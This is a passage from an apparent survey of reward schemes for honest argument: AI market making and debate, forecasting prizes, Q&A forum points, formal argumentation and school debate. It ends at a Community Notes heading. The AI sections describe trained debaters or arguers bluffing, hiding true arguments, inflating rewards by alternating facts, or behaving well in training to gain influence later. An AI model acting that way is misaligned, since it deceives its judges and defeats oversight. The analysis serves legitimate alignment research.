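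Hubinger gives two main reasons to prefer market making to debate. First, a debate tests only the two answers that the debaters defend, while an arguer with no assigned side can use any argument for any answer. Second, Hubinger expects market making's limit on planning to be easier to check. The arguer must be *myopic*, meaning that it cares only about the reward for its next argument, so an overseer would only need to check whether it plans ahead at all. Debaters need a similar limit, because one that planned across many debates might behave well in training to gain influence later. But a debater has to plan within its own debate, so the overseer would need to check how far its plans extend.

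The arguer needs to be myopic because its reward has a weakness: it counts movement in either direction, so swings in the forecast add up. Under the market scoring rule, swings cancel out, because an argument that moves the forecast the wrong way loses as much reward as undoing the move would gain. Suppose the arguer has five facts that would each raise the forecast by 10 points and five that would each lower it by 10. Revealing them all at once earns nothing, but alternating between the two kinds earns 100 points of movement. Hubinger found that Katja Grace had suggested a similar scheme, "How to buy a truth from a liar", which rewards a liar for changing the buyer's mind. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, gave up on that scheme because a liar who planned ahead would divide information into ever smaller pieces.

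Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh generalize market making to decisions of any kind and analyze it as a game. Several copies of a model speak in turn, and the evaluator rewards each for how much it improved her decision, judging the improvement after everyone has spoken. In equilibrium, the first copy says something that no later copy can profitably correct, and the others stay silent. The number of speakers must not be fixed in advance, because a known group could collude to raise its total reward. If the number is left open, the possibility that another speaker will expose them keeps the copies honest.

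This result assumes an evaluator who reasons perfectly and interprets every message correctly, which rules out judge hacking. Hubinger concedes that a human judge may find some false arguments more convincing than any true one, even after hearing every rebuttal. He suggests letting later arguers question a saved copy of an earlier one to expose its lies, but this helps only if the judge recognises the exposure as correct.

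### Arguments that cost too much to defend

A debater can also withhold a true argument because defending it would take too much effort. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe a choice between two options, where the evaluator at first prefers the worse one. A simple argument would change her mind, but a simple, mistaken rebuttal would change it back, and answering that rebuttal would take a great deal of effort. The first speaker foresees this and says nothing. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the resulting loss never exceeds some measure of the effort needed for the defense, but have not yet done so. Word limits in debate training can also lead debaters to withhold true arguments.

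A commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out another way arguments can become too long. Suppose a judge wants the sum of 1,024 numbers but can only add two numbers at a time. In a debate, one side states the total and the totals of the two halves. The other side picks the half whose total it thinks is wrong, and they divide that half again. After ten divisions they reach a single number, which the judge can check. She can accept everything else because a motivated opponent chose not to dispute it. An arguer in market making has no such opponent, so the judge would have to follow all 1,023 additions.

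A designer could let the arguer cite the predictor's own answers to smaller sums. This would shorten the argument if the predictor had already learned those sums correctly. Otherwise, two wrong answers could support each other. For example, the predictor might defend 8 − 5 = 2 by citing 2 + 5 = 8, and vice versa.

Training also might never settle. If the predictor always predicted the judge's final belief correctly, the arguer would earn no reward, so the arguer gains by being unpredictable. Suppose the judge wants to know how many coins in a large set landed heads, and counts each unseen coin as half a head. An arguer that reveals coins at random shifts her estimate by half a head each time, and the predictor cannot foresee which coins she will see before she has to answer. An arguer that ignored how its habits affected the predictor would not adopt this strategy on purpose, but reinforcement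 learning could still favor it because it earns more reward.

### Experiments without training

In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Holmes (2024) built a small version of the procedure and found that openly available language models could play the roles. He had not yet implemented the reinforcement learning, so the demonstration does not show what the reward would teach the models.

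Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran a larger test, also without training. One copy of a model gave a probability for a claim and explained its reasoning. A second copy was prompted to write an argument that would change that probability as much as possible. The two copies repeated this until the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other, or until the first copy had made ten judgments. Gho and colleagues then compared the accuracy of its first and last judgments, for 16 models on five tests of factual, ethical and commonsense questions.

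Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and test. The results varied widely between families of models:

| Models | Average change on the five tests, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Qwen | +6.1 to +10.0 |
| Llama | −0.9 to +5.0 |
| GPT | −1.0 to +2.7 |

Qwen 14B gained 20 points on questions about justice, while gpt-oss-120b, one of the largest models, became less accurate on four of the five tests. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, although debate sometimes improved accuracy more from its own starting point.

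These gains may have little to do with market making. The first copy got several more attempts at each question, and the experiment didn't test how much it would have improved by reconsidering without an opponent. It also gave its own opinion instead of predicting a human's, and that prediction is what is supposed to deter misleading arguments. The stopping rule was loose too, since forecasts of 45%, 50% and 60% would count as settled even though the favored answer had changed. Gho and colleagues assume that both models act in good faith, and they acknowledge that an arguer told to cause the largest possible change might deceive. That danger would be greatest in training, where critics in the debate experiments learned to bluff.

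### A prize for crossing a threshold

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its probabilities for three claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly everything people can. It offered $500,000 to anyone whose analysis moved one of these probabilities past a set threshold. For two of the claims, it offered $1.5 million for a larger shift.

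| Claim | Fund's probability | $500,000 | $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, losing control of it will cause human extinction or drastically limit humanity's future | 15% | Below 7% or above 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by 2043 | 20% | Below 10% or above 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by 2100 | 60% | Below 30% | Not offered |

This rule lies between a belief-shift reward and a verdict-flip reward, because a larger shift could earn more, but only in steps. If one essay had moved the fund from 15% to 34% and the next from 34% to 36%, the thresholds alone would have given the second author $500,000 and the first nothing. Someone with a modest argument therefore had reason to wait until others brought the fund close to a threshold. The market scoring rule would have paid both authors for their share of the movement, but the fund would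 have had to wait decades to learn whether they were right. Instead, the fund's staff judged how far their own beliefs had moved, so an author could win by persuading them of something false.

An argument that the fund's probabilities were already about right could not move them past any threshold. The fund partly made up for this by offering $200,000 for an analysis that became the standard reference on one of the claims, whether or not it changed anyone's mind. It also planned smaller prizes, starting at $15,000, judged by a panel of experienced forecasters.

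Nobody won the large prizes. FTX collapsed in November 2022, the fund's staff resigned, and the competition ended before its December deadline. Open Philanthropy, another charitable funder, ran a replacement in 2023 with $225,000 in prizes. It dropped the thresholds and asked a panel of its staff to choose the essays that had most informed their thinking.

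## Question-and-answer forums, where one answer wins or points are shared

On a question-and-answer site, the asker decides when an answer is good enough and who gets the points, whereas the market scoring rule pays nobody until the sponsor learns the truth. Yahoo! Answers gave 2 points for any answer and 10 more for the one the asker chose as best, according to Jain, Chen and Parkes's *Designing Incentives for Online Question and Answer Forums* (2009). The points had no cash value, but they raised a user's level and place on public leaderboards. Since everyone could read the earlier answers, someone with one useful fact had to choose between posting it immediately and waiting to combine it with what others posted.

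### A model of when to post

*Designing incentives for online question-and-answer forums* (Jain, Chen and Parkes, 2014), the journal version of that study, analyzes this choice as a game. Each of n users has a different piece of information and picks one of a fixed number of rounds in which to post. An answer includes everything from earlier rounds, so later answers are always better. The pieces are interchangeable, so the value to the asker depends only on how many she has, and v(j) denotes the value of any j pieces.

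The asker has a private threshold, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and v(n), and closes the question after the first round in which the value reaches it. Users lose nothing by posting and want as many points as possible. The asker wants a satisfactory answer quickly, so she does best when everyone posts in the first round.

In the model, each additional piece adds less value than the one before if the pieces are substitutes, like two restaurants for the same lunch, and more value if they are complements, like a walking route and a place to eat along it.

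Jain and colleagues compare three rules:

- *Best answer* gives one point to the most complete answer, which is always one from the last round before the question closed. If several users posted in that round, chance decides between them.
- *Approval voting* gives one point to each of the k most recent answers, where k is at least 2 but less than n.
- *Proportional share* divides a single point among the rounds according to how much value each added, and splits each round's share equally among the users who posted in it.

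The best-answer rule is a verdict-flip reward, because the winner is whoever pushed the asker past her threshold. The proportional-share rule resembles a belief-shift reward, except that the total is always one point.

### Two users and one point

Suppose there are two users and two rounds. One piece of information is worth 1 to the asker and two are worth 3, so the pieces are complements. A single piece satisfies her one time in three. The table shows one user's expected points, depending on what the other user does.

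| Rule | Choice | If the other user waits | If the other user posts early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer | Post early | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Best answer | Wait | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Proportional share | Post early | 5/9 | 1/2 |
| Proportional share | Wait | 1/2 | 4/9 |

Under the best-answer rule, a user who posts early and alone wins only if the asker stops after that post. Two times in three, the asker continues, and the other user adds the second piece of information and wins the point. Each user does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so both wait.

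Under proportional share, the early user still gets the whole point if the asker stops, and keeps a third of it if she leaves the question open, for an expected 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3) = 5/9 of a point. A user who waits while the other posts early gets two thirds of a point only if the question is still open, for an expected 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Posting early is now better in both columns.

Proportional sharing works here only because users who wait risk missing the question. If the asker always read both rounds before closing it, the early user would get 1/3 and the late one 2/3, and both would want to wait again.

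Proportional share also works only if the first piece is worth something by itself. If one piece provides a fraction p of the total value, posting early while the other user waits earns 1 − (1 − p)². This exceeds the 1/2 from waiting only if p is above about 0.29. In the example, p is 1/3, which is barely enough. For the log and the lease in the parcel case, p is zero, so proportional share would give neither holder a reason to go first.

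### Larger groups

Under the best-answer rule, the two-user result holds for any number of users. A user's expected reward is proportional to the average value that each answer in their round adds, so users prefer the round in which answers add most. The only equilibrium therefore has everyone posting in the last round when answers are complements and in the first round when they are substitutes. Chen and Waggoner's traders likewise delay with complements and rush with substitutes.

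The other two rules depend on how strongly the pieces interact. Under approval voting, all users post in the same round in every equilibrium, but it may not be the first:

- With substitutes, everyone posts in the first round if one piece alone provides more than k/n of the total value. Otherwise any round can be an equilibrium.
- With complements, everyone waits until the last round if the final piece adds more than k/n of the total value. Otherwise any round can be an equilibrium.

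Under proportional share, users always post immediately when their pieces of information are substitutes. For complements, Jain and colleagues prove their main result for the case where successive pieces add c, 2c, 3c and so on in value. In that case, two users both post in the first round, while three or more all post in the same round, which can be any round.

With three users and k = 2, the rules compare as follows:

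| Rule | Substitutes (pieces add 3, 2, 1) | Complements (pieces add 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Best answer | All in the first round | All in the last round |
| Approval voting | All together, in any round | All together, in any round |
| Proportional share | All in the first round | All together, in any round |

Sharing points permits early answers but does not guarantee them. For example, under proportional share with complements, three users who all post together each expect 1/3 of a point. A user who posts alone before the others expects 11/36, and one who posts alone after them expects 1/4. Since both are less than 1/3, no user wants to post at a different time from the others. If everyone expects the others to wait until the last round, they will all wait.

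Approval voting can cause delays even where best answer causes none. In the substitutes column, suppose everyone waits for the last round. Three users then compete for two points, so each expects 2/3 of a point. A user who instead posts early and alone scores only if the asker stops there, which happens half the time, so that user expects only 1/2. Under best answer, posting early would also earn 1/2, but waiting would earn only 1/3. A larger k widens both the range of complements for which early answers are possible and the range of substitutes for which late answers are possible.

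In equilibrium, users may also post in different rounds. Jain and colleagues give an example of this under proportional share, in which three pieces add 19%, 21% and 60% of the total value. If everyone plans to post in the last round, one user gains by posting early, and if everyone plans to post in the first, one gains by waiting.

Proportional share also requires more of the asker, because she has to put a number on how much each round improved the answer. Under the other rules, she only has to notice when she is satisfied.

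### Why no rule always brings early answers

Jain and colleagues also prove that no reward rule with three particular properties can make immediate posting the only equilibrium for all substitutes and all complements. The first property is that the rule ignores who the users are. The second is that rewards stay the same if everyone posts the same number of rounds later. The third is that users who contribute more value never receive less than users who contribute less, and sometimes receive more.

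The proof uses a case where the pieces are such strong complements that one alone will almost never satisfy the asker. Suppose everyone plans to post in round five. A user who posts alone in round one contributes the least value, so by the third property their reward is below an equal share, and they do better to wait. Posting after round five can't be better either. If it were, then by the second property it would also be better to post after round one when everyone else posts in round one, and immediate posting would not be an equilibrium. So waiting for round five is also an equilibrium.

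A designer who gives up the third property can easily solve the timing problem by dividing the point equally among everyone who posted before the question closed. Users then gain nothing by waiting, and they risk missing the deadline. Equal division does no harm in the model, because every user holds a piece of information that is true, useful and different from all the others. On a real site, however, a redundant answer would receive the same share as the one that solved the problem.

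### Effort and the decision to take part

In this model, answering takes no effort. Ghosh and McAfee (2012), in *Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry*, studied the opposite case, in which effort matters and timing plays no role. Each potential contributor decides whether to answer and how good an answer to write. Better answers take more effort, and even the worst takes some, because its author has to read and understand the question. All contributors are equally able. The site ranks the answers by quality and rewards them by rank.

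Suppose two people might answer, and an answer of quality q costs 1 + q. Their equations give the following results for three schemes that cost the asker about the same on average:

| Reward for the better answer | Reward for the worse answer | Chance that each person answers | Expected quality of the best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 100% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 90% | 5.7 |
| 10.9 | −1 | 83% | 6.0 |

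Sharing the reward ensures that both people answer, but they try less hard because the gap between winning and losing is smaller. Ghosh and McAfee prove that when no reward can be negative, giving everything to the winner produces the best top answer for a given expected cost. A small entry fee that goes to the winner, as in the last row, improves the top answer further, even though fewer people take part. Both results assume that each extra unit of quality never raises cost by a larger percentage than the unit before it.

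A different scheme may suit a site whose goal is to raise the average quality of its answers. If the cost of producing an answer grows exponentially with its quality and the budget is large, paying people to enter raises average quality but lowers the quality of the best answer.

A site cannot transfer attention freely between answers, as it can points. Most people who read the second answer have already read the first, so hiding the second does not bring the first more readers. When attention is the reward, Ghosh and McAfee find that the site should give every rank except the last as much attention as it can, which roughly means showing everything but the worst answer. Ghosh and Hummel (2014) find in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Rank-Order Mechanisms for User-Generated Content* that, on sites with very large audiences, listing contributions in order of their ratings almost always leads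 to higher quality than sharing attention in proportion to the ratings.

The Yahoo! Answers rule, which gives one large reward and the same small reward to everyone else, has some theoretical support. Ghosh's *Social Computing and User-generated Content* describes a result for questions where the quality of an answer depends on expertise, as in medicine or law, and people choose only whether to answer. In that case, a site can always set the two rewards to produce the best outcome for its goals. If quality also depends on effort, no contest can do this when the site ranks answers perfectly, but a contest can when the ranking contains enough errors.

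So dividing the reward can get people to share complementary information sooner, but it can also lead them to put less effort into their answers. How a designer should balance the two is unclear, because Jain and colleagues leave out effort, while Ghosh and McAfee assume that everyone answers at the same time, without building on each other's work. Ghosh lists sequential contributions, and the combined value of a set of contributions, among the problems this research had not yet addressed.

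### Evidence from working sites

Naver Knowledge-iN, a large South Korean site, let askers choose more than one best answer. In its forum on the programming language C++, askers chose the last answer 69% of the time and the next-to-last 51% of the time, according to a study that Jain and colleagues cite. They say this may support their assumption that users build on earlier answers and get credit for the combination. But askers may also stop looking once they have a good answer, so a good answer could come last even if its author ignored the others. On ChangeMyView, where a poster can keep reading after awarding a delta, early challengers did better.

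There is more data on bounties. On Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, anyone can offer between 50 and 500 of their own reputation points for an answer to a question that is at least two days old. The site highlights the question for the seven days the offer lasts. The person offering the points loses them even if no one answers. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Bounties on Technical Q&A Sites*, collected 129,202 questions with bounties from 2011 to 2017. They excluded special cases, such as bounties that rewarded an existing answer, and compared the rest with 12.4 million questions without bounties.

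Users solved 65.5% of the questions with bounties and 48.9% of the others. The difference was much larger for old questions. Among questions still unsolved after 100 days, users solved 55% of those that then received a bounty, but only 1.7% of those that never did. Users also solved more of the questions with larger bounties, from about 63% at 50 points to 88% at 500.

These differences probably overstate the effect of the points. Someone who gives up 500 points for an answer may also write a clearer question and reply to comments, and the highlighting attracts readers whatever the reward. Zhou and colleagues also counted a bounty question as solved if an answer won the bounty, but counted other questions as solved only if the asker had accepted an answer.

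Larger bounties did not bring faster solutions (the correlation between bounty size and time to a solution was −0.02). People may offer more for harder questions, which would hide any gain in speed. But the timing model also predicts no gain, because doubling every reward doubles the value of both posting now and waiting, so the choice between them stays the same. To get answers sooner, a site would have to change how it divides the points. Zhou and colleagues compared bounties of different sizes under one winner-takes-all rule, so their data can't show whether such a change would work.

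### After the spread of AI assistants

Stack Overflow has since lost nearly all of its new questions. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these monthly counts from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014, the peak | 207,169 |
| November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
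| September 2026 | 969 |

The number had almost halved before ChatGPT appeared, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* also says the decline began around 2014. KIberblick reports that many programmers blame the site's culture, in which moderators quickly closed questions as duplicates and beginners faced a harsh tone. But the decline became much steeper once people could ask an AI assistant.

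Studies disagree about who is leaving. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes research on seven communities in the Stack Exchange network, which includes Stack Overflow. In the communities where AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by almost half, while the number of committed regulars hardly changed. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports a University of Auckland study that followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate. Both findings could be true, since regulars don't necessarily have high reputations, and in that case the site is losing both high-reputation contributors and newcomers who might have replaced them.

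Stack Overflow disputes that its site is dying. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company cites a survey in which 64% of developers said they visited less often for simple questions. Developers also reported asking more advanced questions and using the site to check AI answers. The company has launched a trial version of a site where AI agents share knowledge and verify solutions.

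If people take simple questions to AI assistants, the questions left on forums may more often need several people's knowledge. When only one answer can be accepted, these questions give the first person with a useful piece the most reason to wait before posting it. An assistant that learned from old forum answers can also solve a problem without the people who wrote those answers getting any points.

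## Paying for claims that survive attack in formal argumentation

On question-and-answer sites, the asker decides who earned the points. A surviving-claim reward depends instead on whether anyone has successfully attacked a claim. Since attacks can also be attacked, this requires an exact rule for deciding which claims survive. Researchers in formal argumentation, a field between logic and computer science, have developed several such rules, most of them based on a 1995 paper by Phan Minh Dung.

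### Argument graphs and the grounded rule

Dung represented a dispute as a graph. Each argument is a point, with an arrow to every argument it attacks. The graph leaves out the arguments' content and strength.

Suppose the dispute about the parcel turns to a doorbell camera. Three parties hold five arguments:

| Argument | Held by | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| p: the camera technician was on leave that day | Courier company | r |
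| q₁: the camera shows the courier at the door at 2 p.m. | Courier company | – |
| q₂: the camera shows the customer at home at 2 p.m. | Courier company | – |
| r: the technician corrected the camera's clock that morning | Camera maker | s |
| s: the camera's clock was wrong that day | Customer | q₁ and q₂ |

Under the *grounded rule*, the judge accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, sets both groups aside, and repeats with the rest. If every remaining argument has an attacker, she accepts none of them. Here nothing attacks p, so she accepts p and rejects r. That leaves s without an attacker, so she accepts s and rejects q₁ and q₂.

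The rule also has a compact definition. For any set of arguments S, let F(S) be the arguments that S defends:

$$F(S)=\{a : \text{for every } b \text{ attacking } a,\ \text{some } c \in S \text{ attacks } b\}$$

The judge starts with the empty set and applies F until nothing changes. This gives {p}, then {p, s}, then {p, s} again.

### An argument worth hiding

Dung's rule takes the arguments as given, but people in a real dispute choose which ones to reveal. Rahwan and Larson (2008), in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, treated the grounded rule as a game. Each party holds a set of arguments, and all parties simultaneously reveal all, some or none of theirs. The judge applies the rule to everything revealed, and each party wants as many of its own arguments accepted as possible, which formalizes the reward for surviving claims.

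If all three parties reveal everything, the courier company has one accepted argument, p. If it keeps quiet about the technician's leave, nothing attacks r. The judge then accepts r, rejects s, and accepts both q₁ and q₂:

| Party | Accepted arguments if everyone reveals everything | Accepted arguments if the company hides p |
|---|---|---|
| Courier company | 1 (p) | 2 (q₁, q₂) |
| Camera maker | 0 | 1 (r) |
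| Customer | 1 (s) | 0 |

The company doubles its reward without making anything up. The judge relies on a clock she would have distrusted if she had known everything.

Rahwan and Larson assume that a verifier catches invented arguments and removes whoever made them, much as the politician in the minimum-wage example checked every example she received. They consider hiding arguments more insidious because it is "almost impossible to detect in practice". Hiding an argument only works if nobody else has it. If the customer also had the technician's leave record, she would reveal it to protect s, and the company would gain nothing by hiding it. When two debaters are copies of one model, each can usually find the other's arguments, so hiding them should work less often.

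Rewarding each surviving argument makes the problem worse, because the company can cut its footage into ten claims about ten moments. Hiding p would then earn it 10 instead of 1. Penalizing rejected arguments doesn't remove the incentive to hide p. Suppose each accepted argument earns 1 point and each rejected one loses 1. With the original two clips, the company gets 1 − 2 = −1 for revealing everything, 1 for revealing p alone, and 2 for hiding p.

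### When revealing everything is safe

Rahwan and Larson prove that revealing all its arguments is a best choice for each party, whatever the others reveal, if no party holds an argument that directly or indirectly attacks another of its own. An *indirect attack* is a chain of attacks with an odd number of steps. If a attacks b and b attacks c, then a helps c by removing its attacker. If c also attacks d, then a hurts d. A new argument can overturn an accepted one only through a chain of odd length, so a party with no such chain among its own arguments can't hurt itself by revealing one.

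In the camera example, the chain from p through r and s to q₁ has three steps, and so does the chain to q₂. The company's three arguments look consistent when it prepares its case, and the conflict appears only after the camera maker and the customer have spoken. The company may therefore not know beforehand whether the condition holds.

The 2008 paper also states the converse, that truthful revealing requires the absence of such chains. Rahwan and Larson correct this with a counterexample in *Argumentation and Game Theory* (2009). Suppose the company also has a photograph of the camera's display beside an accurate clock, which attacks s directly. The judge now rejects s whether or not she learns of the technician's leave. All four of the company's arguments survive, so it has no reason to hide any. The exact condition for truthfulness is that no party can ever increase its number of accepted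 arguments by hiding some. Rahwan and Larson acknowledge that this condition is hard to check in practice.

Even where the condition holds, the theorem addresses only withheld arguments, and redundant ones still earn as much as the rest.

### Caring about one argument

Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé say in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics* that, in practice, people in a dispute seldom care how many of their arguments survive. They study parties that each want one particular *focal argument* accepted and value their other arguments only as support for it. This is close to caring about the verdict, especially if the focal argument is the party's answer to the question.

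A party can still gain by hiding an argument. If the company's focal argument is q₁, it loses when it reveals p and wins when it hides p. But the condition that rules out such gains is weaker than before. Revealing everything is now a best choice for every party if none of its own arguments directly or indirectly attacks its focal argument. Conflicts among its other arguments don't matter. If the company cared only about a signed delivery receipt that had nothing to do with the camera, it would have no motive to hide p, whereas a company rewarded for the number of its arguments that survive would still hide it.

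It would have no motive to reveal p either. By the theorem, revealing everything is never worse than hiding something, but the two can be equally good. If finding or presenting an argument takes any effort, a party rewarded for one focal argument will leave out whatever does not support it. Rewarding each surviving argument gives the party a reason to mention those other arguments too, which is its main advantage over rewarding the verdict.

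Rahwan and colleagues also drop the assumption that a verifier catches lies. Truthfulness is then guaranteed if one more condition holds: no argument outside a party's own set may directly or indirectly defend its focal argument. Otherwise the party could falsely claim to have that argument. The camera example also fails this condition, because r belongs to the camera maker and defends q₁ by attacking s. The company could present r if the camera maker stayed silent. The condition fails whenever one party lacks a useful argument for its side that another party has, which is a common reason for having several people in a discussion.

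### Speaking in turn

These results assume that everyone reveals their arguments at once. Rahwan and Larson use the example of a couple choosing between football and the ballet to show how much taking turns can change the outcome. Brian prefers football and Alice the ballet, but both would rather go to either than stay at home. Each has an irrefutable objection to the other's choice: Alice could say she is too ill to be outdoors, and Brian that his ex-wife will be at the ballet. If they both raise their objections, neither proposal survives and they stay at home.

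If Alice speaks first, she should open with her objection to football before anyone has mentioned it. Brian then does best to withhold his own objection, since raising it would only keep them at home, and Alice can safely propose the ballet. If Brian speaks first, he can get his way by the same method. In both cases, the second speaker withholds a relevant and decisive argument.

In *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation*, Maher (2020) studied a longer game in which two players dispute a single focal argument. They take turns adding arguments. The proponent must end each of her turns with the focal argument accepted, and the opponent must end each of hers with it not accepted. A player who can't do this loses. Neither player knows which arguments the other holds in reserve.

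In this game, adding a surplus argument never helps. If part of a move is enough, the player can save the rest in case she needs it later. Playing it early gives her opponent information and can backfire. In one of Maher's examples, a player loses a game she could have won because she makes an unnecessary point that attacks another of her own arguments, which she would have needed on her next turn. The game therefore eliminates redundant arguments, but it also encourages each player to hold back anything she doesn't need yet, and the judge never hears those arguments if the game ends before she needs them.

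### Arguments that attack each other

The grounded rule is very cautious. If two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks either one, the judge accepts neither, and both parties get nothing. Rahwan and Larson point out that accepting one of them would benefit one party without making anyone worse off. *Preferred semantics* is a more generous rule. The judge accepts a set of arguments that don't attack each other and that defend themselves against every attack from outside, and she can't add more arguments to the set without breaking one of these requirements.

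There may be several such sets, and the judge then has to choose one. In *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics* (2010), Pan, Larson and Rahwan prove that no fixed rule for choosing can treat all parties and all arguments alike. If two arguments attack each other, their positions are symmetrical, so any fixed choice between them favors a party's name or an argument's label.

Choosing a set at random is fair but brings back the incentive to hide arguments, even where the grounded condition seems to rule it out. Pan and colleagues give an example with seven parties and eight arguments. One party holds arguments B and F and wants F accepted. No chain of odd length leads from B to F. If the party reveals both, F is in one of three possible sets, so it has a one-in-three chance of being accepted. If the party hides B, F is in one of two possible sets, and its chance rises to one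 half. Hiding B helps because B, although it does not attack F, changes which combinations of the other parties' arguments can stand together.

Pan and colleagues could guarantee truthfulness under random choice only if a party's other arguments have no bearing on its focal argument, meaning that no chain of attacks runs between them in either direction. They recover the grounded rule's weaker condition by using *ideal semantics*, in which the judge accepts the largest self-defending set whose members belong to every preferred set. There is always exactly one such set, so the judge doesn't have to choose. But two arguments that attack each other still both earn nothing. These rules don't let the judge both resolve a standoff in one party's favor and keep the simpler guarantee that parties will reveal what they know.

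### A judge who accepts whatever stands unrefuted

In all of these models, everyone agrees on which arguments attack which, but the judge of a real debate has to decide for herself whether an objection succeeds. The obvious instruction, to listen to both sides and choose the answer she thinks more likely, can give a poor signal for training debaters.

Early in training, both debaters argue badly. If the judge catches one of them in a false statement, she learns little about which answer is right, because the other debater may be just as unreliable. An honest verdict may therefore leave the false statement unpunished, and it gives no credit for an improved argument that doesn't quite change her mind.

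Late in training, the judge may trust one side so much that exposing its lies doesn't change the verdict. Suppose one debater always picks its answer first, and by now that answer is right 95% of the time. Its opponent exposes a false statement of a kind that is three times as common when the answer is wrong. The odds in favor of the answer fall from 19:1 to 19:3, which still leaves an 86% chance that it is right. An honest judge therefore rules for the debater who lied, and the threat of losing no longer keeps that debater truthful.

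Designers can reduce both problems by assigning the sides in advance and rewarding each debater with the probability the judge gives their side, instead of with a win or a loss. Arnesen and colleagues did both, and their judge's accuracy rose, so honest judging provides some useful signal.

A stricter alternative is that the first debater to say something false loses, where "false" means that the judge thinks so after hearing the opponent's objections. If nobody does, she picks the more likely answer as before. This rule punishes lies directly, but it also punishes explanation. Suppose the judge wants the sum of 3, 8, 5 and 9 and has time for only one addition. One debater only says 27. The other says 25, and explains that the first two numbers make 11, the last two make 14, and 11 plus 14 is 25. The judge can confirm any one step of this explanation, but she can't establish that 27 is false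 unless she takes the other steps on trust. The debater who explained has also made three extra statements, and a slip in any of them would lose the debate, so both debaters do better to state only a total.

Accepting every undisputed claim solves this problem. The debater who said 27 must dispute one of the three steps, and the judge can check any of them with her one addition. If the debater disputes none, the judge accepts all three and rejects 27. The debate procedure for adding 1,024 numbers relies on the same presumption.

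However, the presumption gives a great advantage to whoever speaks last. Nothing attacks the final argument, so under the grounded rule the judge must accept it and reject whatever it attacks. A critic in one of the debate-training experiments sometimes saved its attack for its last turn. Ending the debate at a random moment does not solve the problem if the judge treats every reply as a successful refutation. If the debate continues after each turn with probability 0.9, a debater who opens with a false claim and answers every objection with another false claim will have the last word 53% of the time.

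A better remedy is to settle each disputed claim in its own shorter debate. When no time is left, the judge relies on what she can see and gives no credit for bare assertion. A claim that nobody challenged with five steps remaining then counts as one that its author could have defended for five steps. This is weaker than counting the claim as true, and in the last step the lack of a challenge is no evidence for the claim. The method also assumes that the opponent notices mistakes and has reason to challenge them, which may not be the case at the start of training. It works best where a chain of challenges ends in something the judge can check, as in arithmetic.

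### Unanswered arguments in school debate

American school and college debaters have long worked under a similar presumption. In policy debate, two-person teams argue for and against a government measure, and under the "burden of rejoinder" any argument a team concedes counts as true for the rest of the round. Sounding Out!'s *Easy Listening* (2012), by a former college debate director, describes how this leads debaters to practice *spreading*, or presenting more arguments than the other team can answer. The best speak at up to 400 words a minute, although studies put the limit of comfortable listening at around 210. Some teams search for obscure arguments that their opponents will not have prepared for, and a team may lose the round by overlooking a far-fetched chain of events ending in nuclear war.

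A rule that rewarded each surviving claim would give teams a reason to make many thin claims. If a claim takes 10 words and an answer takes 30, a team with 300 words can make 30 claims, but opponents with the same allowance can answer only 10. The other 20 survive and earn credit.

But in school debate, a team can win with one important argument after losing a dozen small ones, because judges don't count how many arguments survive. The *General Debate Judge Guide* tells judges to treat a dropped argument as valid even if they disagree with it, and to write down which arguments won the round and why. Ethos Debate's coaching article *collapsing is only scary if youre a building* notes that even spreading teams don't carry every argument to the end. They make many arguments early, see which ones their opponents answer badly, and concentrate on those.

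Making many arguments helps a team even when one surviving argument is enough to win. If opponents have a 5% chance of failing to answer any given argument properly, a team that makes ten arguments has a 40% chance that at least one survives, and a team that makes twenty has a 64% chance. School debate is therefore better evidence about treating silence as agreement than about rewarding each surviving argument, which would also reward the unimportant arguments that debaters now abandon halfway through the round.

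It is also unclear how much of the speed comes from the rule. Corbit (2017), a dissertation on college debate judging with a case study of a 2014 national championship final, found that judges' standards shape how teams prepare and that their feedback reinforced speed. But The 3NR's *Debaters Have Been Criticized For Speaking Too Fast For Over 100 Years* (2020) traces the complaint to a 1918 article by a Minnesota professor, half a century before spreading is usually thought to have begun. One test found no support for the idea that fast speech or large amounts of evidence bring success at tournaments, though a tactic may no longer separate winners from losers if most teams already use it.

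The best evidence would come from comparing similar teams whose judges were given different instructions. Instructions do differ between leagues. NCFCA, a US debate league, asks judges to decide who was most persuasive and to consider the quality and depth of the arguments. But teams choose their leagues, so a difference in speaking speed between leagues would not by itself show that the instructions caused it.

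A designer who wants to reward claims that survive attack without encouraging people to make more of them could require readers to approve a claim before rewarding it, as Community Notes does, or limit the number of claims. The drawback of a limit is that two arguments for the same point are sometimes worth having. In another of Maher's examples, a player has to defeat two of her rival's arguments and can use either one argument that attacks both or two that attack one each. Her rival can refute the single argument and win, but he has no reply that defeats both of the others.

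## Community Notes, where credit depends on agreement across opposing raters

Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, gives writers credit only for notes that raters with opposing views have approved. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. Everyone else sees a note only if enough raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. X, then called Twitter, launched the system as Birdwatch in January 2021.

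### How a note becomes Helpful

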